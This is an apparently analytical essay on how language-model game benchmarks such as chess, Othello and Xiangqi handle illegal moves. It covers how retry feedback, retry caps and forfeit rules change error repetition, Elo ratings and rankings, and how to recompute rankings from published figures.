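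The instruction not to repeat a failed move had almost no effect. Quoting the move made a repeat more likely, presumably because the move then appeared twice in the model's input. LLM Chess quotes the illegal move, and Kaggle's guide recommends doing so. For small models, that may be a mistake if the conversation already includes the move. But if a harness starts a new prompt without the failed reply, the quotation may be the model's only record of what it tried.

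When the record showed the same move failing twice, the model was typically 5.4 times as likely to choose it again as after one failure. This is another reason not to treat retries as independent. When many are allowed, the last may be much less likely than the first to produce a legal move.

Describing the failure without naming the move seemed the best remedy on the fixed test moves, removing 76% of the average increase in the failed move's probability across all eight models. But it didn't reduce repeats in free play, where the models chose the failed moves themselves. It also made the failed move more likely for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

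### Why a clean retry fails

Deleting the failed attempt leaves the model with the same text that produced the error. Under greedy decoding, that text produces the same illegal move on every retry. Random sampling can produce a different move, but the probability of each move is unchanged. If the illegal move had a probability of 90%, three further attempts would all repeat it 73% of the time.

The difference in repeat rate between the clean retry and the usual record came entirely from Qwen2.5-0.5B in Othello and Sokoban. In Othello, the model's repeat rate was 98% with the clean retry and 1% with the record. In Sokoban, the rates were 90% and 52%. In each of the other four combinations of model and game, the two methods gave the same rate, which ranged from 89% to 97% across the combinations.

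*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) recommends clearing failed attempts before a retry. In its statistical model, attempts that follow a failure have a higher error rate because the earlier mistakes remain in the context. If the error rate for one step is 10% in a clean context and 40% after a failure, clearing raises the success rate of a one-step retry from 60% to 90%. But this assumes that the clean attempt is a new random draw, which is false for a language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

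Gumaan's earlier *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found the same problem with tool calls, in which a model asks a program to perform an action. Repeats rose from 31% to 80% of failed actions when the harness deleted the failed attempts. Compared with the normal error message, neither a bare category name nor a full explanation with a hint clearly changed the probability of a repeat. The test didn't measure whether the explanation made the correct action easier to find, which is the main reason to provide one.

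### A ban on repeats produces other illegal moves

Banning failed moves almost eliminated exact repeats, but the share of illegal moves in free play fell only from 81% to 79%. The models mostly replaced one illegal move with another. Qwen2.5-0.5B did this in Othello even without a ban. With the usual record, every move it tried was illegal, but only 1% of its failed moves were repeats.

A ban can still help where most alternatives are legal. In Connect Four, usually only a few columns are full. When Gumaan combined the ban with the description that omits the move, Qwen2.5-0.5B's illegal moves in Connect Four fell from 32% to 5%, and it won seven of eight games instead of five. In Othello, few of the 64 squares are legal at any time, so a different square is usually illegal too. Chess is between the two, and closer to Othello when a player is in check.

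The free games are weak evidence about playing strength, since the two models rarely made a legal move and each played only eight games per version. But they show that a low repeat rate is a poor measure of recovery. A benchmark should report how often the next attempt is legal, and it can report exact repeats separately to show when a model is stuck.

### A checker that lists the legal moves

*Generalization or Memorization?* tested a checker on chess puzzles where the aim was to find a forced checkmate. The paper's own model, KinGPT, gave legal moves in up to 99.5% of positions after training on puzzles. The checker experiment used four other models, two of which were versions of ChessGPT trained on chess text.

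Each model got up to ten attempts per position, either without feedback or with a checker. The checker rejected illegal moves and used a chess engine to reject legal moves that didn't bring checkmate closer. The table shows the percentage of positions in which the model gave at least one legal move.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts, no feedback | Up to ten attempts with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
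| RedPajama 3B | 19.3 | 50.8 | 95.3 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 5.5 | 51.5 | 81.3 |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3 | 94.8 | 97.3 |

The two general models did much better with the checker, but the rejection message listed every legal move in the position, so a model only had to copy one. The result therefore shows how useful a list of legal moves is after an error, but not whether the description of the error helped.

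With feedback, RedPajama also found the best move more often, in 21.2% of positions compared with 2.0% after ten attempts without feedback. Much of this improvement could be luck. In the paper's example of a legal but rejected move, the error message lists 32 alternatives. A player picking nine of them at random, with repeats allowed, would have about a 25% chance of picking any particular one.

The checker was less useful to ChessGPT-Base, which found the best move in 58.7% of positions with ten plain attempts but only 33.8% with the checker. The paper suggests that feedback adds less when a model has already learned much of the information the checker provides. That could explain a small gain, but not why the checker did worse than plain retries. The long lists and rejected moves may have made the model less likely to answer in the way it was trained to. Testing the checker without the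 list would help show whether this is true.

When a model repeated its previous move, the harness added no new feedback. After three unusable replies in a row, it cleared the conversation, so the model started over from the same prompt. The model could still give a different answer because it used random sampling.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on graph colouring, planning and arithmetic puzzles, and found that the amount of detail in a checker's feedback often made little difference. Most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable way to recognise a correct one. Chess harnesses also have a reliable checker, because the program that rejects illegal moves never makes a mistake about the rules.

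### How far the small-model results may carry over

Gumaan's eight models are far smaller than those on current leaderboards and had to give a move without reasoning first, so their exact figures should not be applied to large models. In the tool-calling study, the larger models within a family copied less. A line through the results would reach zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can move that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against relying on it.

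Training matters as well as size. Gumaan tested one model, OLMo 2 1B, at different stages of training. The gain was −0.52 nats per token in the original model. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it was −0.12, with an interval that includes zero. Large commercial models have had much more training after their first stage, so they may well copy less for this reason too.

Even larger models can do worse when their prompt contains an error. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models by showing them a wrong solution to a problem before they attempted it. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, this cut accuracy from 52% to 19% for GPT-OSS-20B, from 88% to 82% for GPT-5 and from 94% to 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. In further tests, accuracy still fell when the prompt labelled the solution as wrong.

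*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a task where models kept a running total. When the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier conversation, models without a reasoning stage made more new errors, and larger models were no less affected. Models with a reasoning stage were unaffected. The wrong totals belonged to earlier steps, whereas Cheng and colleagues showed a full wrong solution to the current problem. A retry in a game falls between these cases, because the error concerns the current position but the harness may show only the move and not the reasoning behind it.

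Models can also repeat earlier errors when answering multiple-choice questions. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of the wrong answers from seven open models matched an error already in the conversation. Some of those matches would occur by chance, since each question has only a few wrong options.

The high correction rates in *XiangqiBench* are the most direct evidence about strong models in games. They make it unlikely that such a model usually gets stuck after an error message, but they don't show which wording works best. In *ChessArena*, by contrast, GPT-4.1 often kept failing in the same position. The results don't show whether the failed move in the conversation or a persistent misreading of the board caused this.

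The problem with a clean retry should affect any model that answers the same prompt the same way, whatever its size. The effects of quoting a move or explaining a failure need separate tests. Layout also matters. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that, across 13 open models, the same report of a failed tool call led to different behaviour depending on where it appeared and how much of the earlier exchange the harness kept.

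Researchers could test a benchmark's error message with a small experiment. They would collect positions in which a model's first move was illegal, then have the model continue several times from each position under four conditions: a bare error message, a message that quotes the illegal move, a message that explains why it was illegal, and no record of the failure. The shares of repeated and legal moves would show which message helps, without access to the model's internal probabilities.

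## How the rule changes the ranking

The benchmarks described so far handle illegal moves in very different ways.

| Benchmark | Legal-move list | Error feedback | Retry cap | Sanction | Published legality figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game Arena, chess | no | bare | 3 per turn | forfeit | retries per game |
| chessbenchllm | no | bare | 1 per game | forfeit | share of legal attempts |
| LLM Chess | on request | quotes the move, adds the FEN | 2 per turn | forfeit | illegal moves and malformed replies per 1,000 moves |
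| *ChessArena* | with and without | an instruction | 5 per turn | forfeit | malformed replies, illegal moves and forfeits |
| SPIN-Bench | yes | unclear | 10, probably per turn | forfeit | games lost through illegal moves; illegal moves per turn |
| XiangqiBench | sighted setting only | resends the list in the sighted setting | 2 per turn | forfeit | share of illegal moves corrected |
| Topsakal and colleagues' grid games | no | gives the reason | 3, 6 or 15 by game; count unclear | disqualification | invalid moves by reason |
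| TextArena, chess | normally | a reason, sometimes uninformative | 1, consecutive | forfeit | no standard figure |
| clembench | varies by game | varies by game | varies by game | aborted episode | share of episodes played |
| Game Reasoning Arena | yes | none | 0 | game ends without a winner | illegal moves in the log |
| Game Arena, poker | no | bare | 1, consecutive | check or fold | none |
| Lucca's hexfolk | restricted version only | none | 0 | turn ends | share of invalid decisions |

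### How forfeits can reverse a ranking

Suppose a model's first attempt on any turn is illegal with probability q, and each retry fails with probability r. With k retries per turn, the model runs out of attempts only if the first attempt and all k retries fail, which has probability q × r^k. Its chance of getting through n turns without a forfeit is

(1 − q × r^k)^n

Two hypothetical models, A and B, play the same opponent, which never forfeits. Model A scores 0.70 in the games it finishes, but 5% of its first attempts are illegal. Model B scores 0.55 in the games it finishes, but 0.5% of its first attempts are illegal. Each game lasts 40 turns per player, which is realistic for chess. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Game Arena now ranks models across ten games, reports an average of 42.2 for chess on the platform.

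| Rule | A finishes | A scores | B finishes | B scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 12.9% | 0.09 | 81.8% | 0.45 |
| One retry, as reliable as a first attempt (r = q) | 90.5% | 0.63 | 99.9% | 0.55 |
| One retry, half of retries fail (r = 0.5) | 36.3% | 0.25 | 90.5% | 0.50 |
| Two retries, r = 0.5 | 60.5% | 0.42 | 95.1% | 0.52 |
| Three retries, r = 0.5 | 77.8% | 0.545 | 97.5% | 0.536 |
| Five retries, r = 0.5 | 93.9% | 0.66 | 99.4% | 0.55 |

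B leads under three of these rules and A under the other three, although neither model's play changes. A score of s corresponds to an Elo difference of 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) from the opponent. By this formula, B is 367 points above A with no retry, and A is 60 points above B with one independent retry. A would lead by 112 points if neither model ever forfeited.

A retry can fail much more often than a first attempt because it takes place in a position where the model has already given an illegal move. Suppose A always moves legally in nine positions out of ten but gives an illegal move half the time in the tenth. Its overall q is still 5%, but every retry comes in a hard position, so r is 50%. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests models on positions from the board game Ludo, found errors concentrated in this way. Qwen-Plus gave illegal moves in 4% of positions overall, but in 43% of those where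 the dice roll would take a piece past the finish.

The order of A and B depends on r^k, the share of failed first attempts that the retries do not correct. A leads only if this share is below about 13%. At r = 0.5, two retries leave 25% uncorrected and three leave 12.5%, so the third retry puts A ahead. The best models on XiangqiBench corrected roughly 90% or more of their illegal moves, but some weaker ones corrected hardly any without the board.

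The ranking can also depend on whether the retry cap applies per turn or per game. A ranks first with one retry per turn. With one retry for the whole game, and assuming its errors are independent, A finishes only 39% of its games and scores 0.27, so B ranks first with 0.54.

The ranking also depends on game length. Without retries, A leads in games of up to five turns and trails in longer ones. On Game Arena, a bargaining game averages 3.9 turns per side and Four in a Row, a version of Connect Four, averages 11.5. Under a strict rule, A could rank first in the bargaining game and B first in Four in a Row, even if each model's skill and error rate were the same in both games.

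The calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant throughout a game and that all games are the same length, but both vary in practice. It also assumes that the forfeited games would have gone as well as the finished ones, and that the opponent never forfeits, which is true of a chess engine but not of another language model.

### The few direct tests

A direct test would rank the same models under two different caps or sanctions and change nothing else. None of the benchmarks in the table appears to have a published test of this kind, so the evidence comes from less controlled comparisons.

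*ChessArena* tested models with and without a list of legal moves, keeping the retry cap and the sanction the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 133 points ahead of GPT-4.1 with the list and 7 points behind without it. In blitz mode, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 29 points above the random mover with the list to 42 below it without the list. The rating intervals overlap in all of these comparisons, so the reversals may be due to chance, but they are consistent with some models depending on the list more than others.

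GPT-5.5 trails Claude Fable 5.2 by different margins on two chess leaderboards that both withhold the list of legal moves. On chessbenchllm, its high-effort version is about 1,490 points behind. On Game Arena's chess leaderboard of November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues place it ninth of 39 models, 69 points behind. Both benchmarks supply the position and the earlier moves, but their limits on retries differ.

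The forfeit formula suggests that this difference could explain most of the gap. On chessbenchllm, 97.2% of GPT-5.5's attempts are legal. If 2.8% of its first attempts and half of its retries fail, a cap of one retry per game would end about 49% of its 40-turn games in a forfeit. A model that forfeited that share of its games against the random mover and won the rest would be rated about 404. GPT-5.5's actual rating is 378. This doesn't prove the explanation, because the prompts, move notation and perhaps reasoning settings also differ, and Game Arena has since updated its harness.

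After that update, Plomecka and colleagues reran eight of 23 models under the new harness. Of the 253 pairs of models, 34 changed order, and some models moved by up to eight places. The 15 models that kept their old results moved by at most one place relative to one another. Changing the harness can therefore reorder a ranking, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the retry rule for illegal moves, because a harness also includes the prompt and the parser.

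*MEMO* (2026) compared five prompts for Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. The prompts gave the same rules in different styles, including a gladiator theme and a spy mission, and the model rankings differed considerably between them. A test of two retry caps would therefore need a control, such as a prompt reworded without changing the rules, to show that the cap had a larger effect on the rankings than the rewording.

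The problem also occurs outside games. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) scored the same models under 26 configurations of a question-answering test. The model gemma4-31b came first in 16 of them, typically by about 180 questions, and qwen3-14b came first in eight, typically by about 100. Which of the two won depended mainly on the prompt template.

The rule matters much less when failures are rare. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategy games played for chips, substitutes a random legal move when it can't use a model's answer. This happened on 13 of GPT-5.4's 11,021 moves. A parser error had also caused some unnecessary substitutions, but dropping the 54 affected matches changed no rating by more than about 0.010 chips per game. Leaving out a whole class of games changed ratings by up to 0.28.

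Lucca and Gumaan both varied the harness while keeping the models fixed, but they tested only small models. Lucca's free-text versions hardly played, and 68% of Gumaan's free games reached the step limit without a result, so neither experiment shows how much a retry cap would change a ranking of capable players.

### What forfeits do to the opponents' ratings

A forfeit also gives the opponent a win, which affects the opponent's rating. If a model forfeits a fifth of its games, whoever the opponent is, then each opponent wins about a fifth of its games against that model by forfeit.

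| Opponent's true strength | Expected score without forfeits | Score with forfeits | Elo points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points weaker | 0.91 | 0.73 | 230 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.40 | 70 |
| 400 points stronger | 0.09 | 0.07 | 42 |

The weakest opponent gains most from the forfeits, because it would otherwise have lost nearly all of these games. Judged only by its results against this model, it looks 230 points stronger than it is. The weakest and strongest opponents are 800 points apart but appear only about 613 apart. Forfeits therefore lower the model's own rating and also make its opponents look closer in strength than they are.

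The forfeiting model's rating then depends on which opponents it plays. This matters on Game Arena, which no longer gives every pair the same number of games. Its scheduler stops matching two models once their results show with enough confidence which one is better, and chess pairs have played an average of 12.4 games out of a maximum of 40. A model that sometimes forfeits will probably get a higher rating if it plays mostly close rivals than if it plays many weak opponents.

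Plomecka and colleagues found a similar effect with a different cause. They simulated adding each model to the ranking with a scheduler that matched it mostly with opponents of similar rating. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings because a model's strength differs between games, so one rating can't fit all its results. Forfeits create the same kind of mismatch within a single game.

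Human tournaments face a related problem when a player withdraws. If the organisers count the remaining games as forfeits, opponents who have already lost to that player get nothing, while those who have not yet played them get a full point. *Bayesian Imputation for Unplayed Games in Round-Robin Chess Tournaments* (2026) criticises this as a windfall unrelated to how the games would probably have gone. In a benchmark where every pair plays equally often, such luck mostly evens out, but it may not if failures come in bursts, for example because a server returns incomplete replies while a model plays one particular opponent.

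### Whether an early forfeit says anything about strength

Some researchers would exclude forfeits. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026), a study of professional esports, excluded 1,446 walkovers and forfeits because a forfeit "is not a contest". This reasoning applies well to the winner of an early forfeit in a language-model game, such as o3 in its short games against Kimi K2.

The comparison with esports forfeits applies less well to the loser, because those forfeits had no record of any rounds played. A model that uses up all its attempts on move 8 has tried to play and failed at something the game requires. A series of such failures is good evidence that the model can't complete a game under that rule, but poor evidence of how well it would play if it could. *LUDOBENCH* likewise calls the strategy of a model with about 40% illegal moves difficult to interpret.

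Rescoring without the forfeits leaves little data for the models that forfeit most often. With no retries, model A would finish about five games out of 40, so the 95% margin of error on its score of 0.70 would be roughly 0.40 either way. Reducing the margin to 0.10 takes about 81 finished games. To finish that many, A would have to start about 630 games with no retries, but only about 104 with three retries and r = 0.5.

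The finished games are also a biased sample. Suppose a model would win half its games if all were played to the end, its wins take 30 turns and its losses 50, and 5% of its first attempts at a move are illegal. With no retries, it finishes 21% of the games it would win but only 8% of those it would lose, so it wins 74% of its finished games instead of 50%. With three retries and r = 0.5, it wins 53%. A lenient cap therefore lets more games finish and makes the finished games more representative.

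### One score or two

The argument for including legality in a playing-strength score is that following the rules is part of playing. Human chess ratings don't measure it as a separate skill. Plomecka and colleagues similarly count finding legal moves as part of tactical reasoning, one of the skills they say games demand. On their scale for tactical reasoning, the highest level is for games in which breaking a constraint or missing an immediate consequence decides the outcome. Their expert raters gave chess 4.13 out of 5.

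A single score also avoids the incentive that Game Reasoning Arena may create, to escape a lost position by making an illegal move.

The main argument for scoring legality and skill separately is that a combined score has to weigh one against the other, and the retry cap sets that weight more or less by accident. Suppose model B's share of illegal first attempts rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, or one more per 100 turns. With no retries, B loses 112 Elo points. If half of all retries fail, it loses 64 points with one retry and 18 with three. Nothing about chess makes one of these penalties more appropriate than the others, and most designers probably didn't consider the penalty when they chose the cap.

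*Debunking the Chessboard*, an early analysis of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, already treated Elo and the ability to play legal moves as separate questions. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues want future versions of Game Arena to distinguish abilities instead of reducing them to a "single opaque score", but their chess Elo still counts forfeits as ordinary losses. The README for LLM Chess separates chess skill from durability, but a forfeited game still lowers a model's Win/Loss score.

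A combined score can even fall when a model's legal moves get better. In a test of single moves, *ChessArena* measured how much better a model's move was than the average legal move, by Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. An illegal move counted as a zero chance of winning, or −100%. Because *ChessArena* also published the share of legal moves, a reader can recover the quality of the legal ones:

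legal moves only = (combined score + share of illegal moves) / share of legal moves

| Model | Legal-move list | Legal moves | Combined score | Legal moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 97.5% | +20.5% | +23.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 71.6% | +6.2% | +48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 99.4% | +46.5% | +47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 85.5% | +36.5% | +59.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 99.6% | +25.6% | +26.1% |
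| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 68.4% | −17.7% | +20.3% |

Without the list, GPT-4.1's combined score fell by more than two thirds, but its legal moves were on average twice as far above the average move as with it. The improvement in its legal moves could be partly because GPT-4.1 found them mostly in positions where a good move was obvious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's combined score of −17.7% makes it look worse than a player choosing legal moves at random, but its legal moves were clearly better than random ones.

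A combined score is reasonable for a user who wants an agent that finishes games unaided, provided the penalty for an illegal move is about as severe as the consequences of a failure would be for that user. A claim about how well a model plays chess should present the two figures side by side.

### Working back from the published figures

Four figures are enough to undo most of a rule's effect: first-attempt legality, retries per turn, the share of games forfeited by each side, and the score in finished games. If a benchmark leaves out the last of these, a reader can calculate it. If a model's overall score is s, it forfeits a fraction f of its games and its opponents forfeit a fraction g, its score in the remaining games is

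w = (s − g) / (1 − f − g)

GPT-4.1's results in *ChessArena* without the list of legal moves show how much forfeits can matter. Of its 106 games, opponents forfeited 53 and GPT-4.1 forfeited 34. It won 14 of the remaining 19, while o3 won 7 of its 14 games that didn't end in a forfeit. However, o3 played many of its games against the much stronger Maia-1100, so these results don't show that GPT-4.1 is the better player. Comparing the two would require refitting the ratings using only the finished games and the opponents in them. The totals are approximate because *ChessArena*'s forfeit counts are not entirely consistent.

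Predicting the result under a different cap requires q and r. First-attempt legality gives q directly, as 1 minus the legality. The average number of retries per turn then gives r, because with a cap of k it equals

q × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1))

A model's retry count doesn't determine how often it forfeits. With a cap of three retries per turn, a model that averages one retry every four turns could forfeit about 1% of its 40-turn games or 51% of them. The rate is about 1% if the model fails on 22.5% of first attempts and 10% of retries, and 51% if it fails on 14.3% of first attempts and half of its retries. Game Arena's September report gives retries but not forfeits, so readers can't distinguish these two cases for its weakest models.

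Complete logs are better than any of these averages. If a benchmark allowed three retries per turn and recorded every attempt, a researcher could find the exact results under a cap of zero, one or two by ending each game at the first turn where a player exceeds the stricter cap. Play before that turn would have been the same, unless the prompt mentions the cap and the models would have played more carefully under a stricter one. The method needs no new games and no assumption about r. It doesn't work for a looser cap, because the logs contain no fifth attempt.

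If the logs that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released include the rejected replies, anyone could recalculate Game Arena's chess ranking under each stricter cap and see which models change rank.
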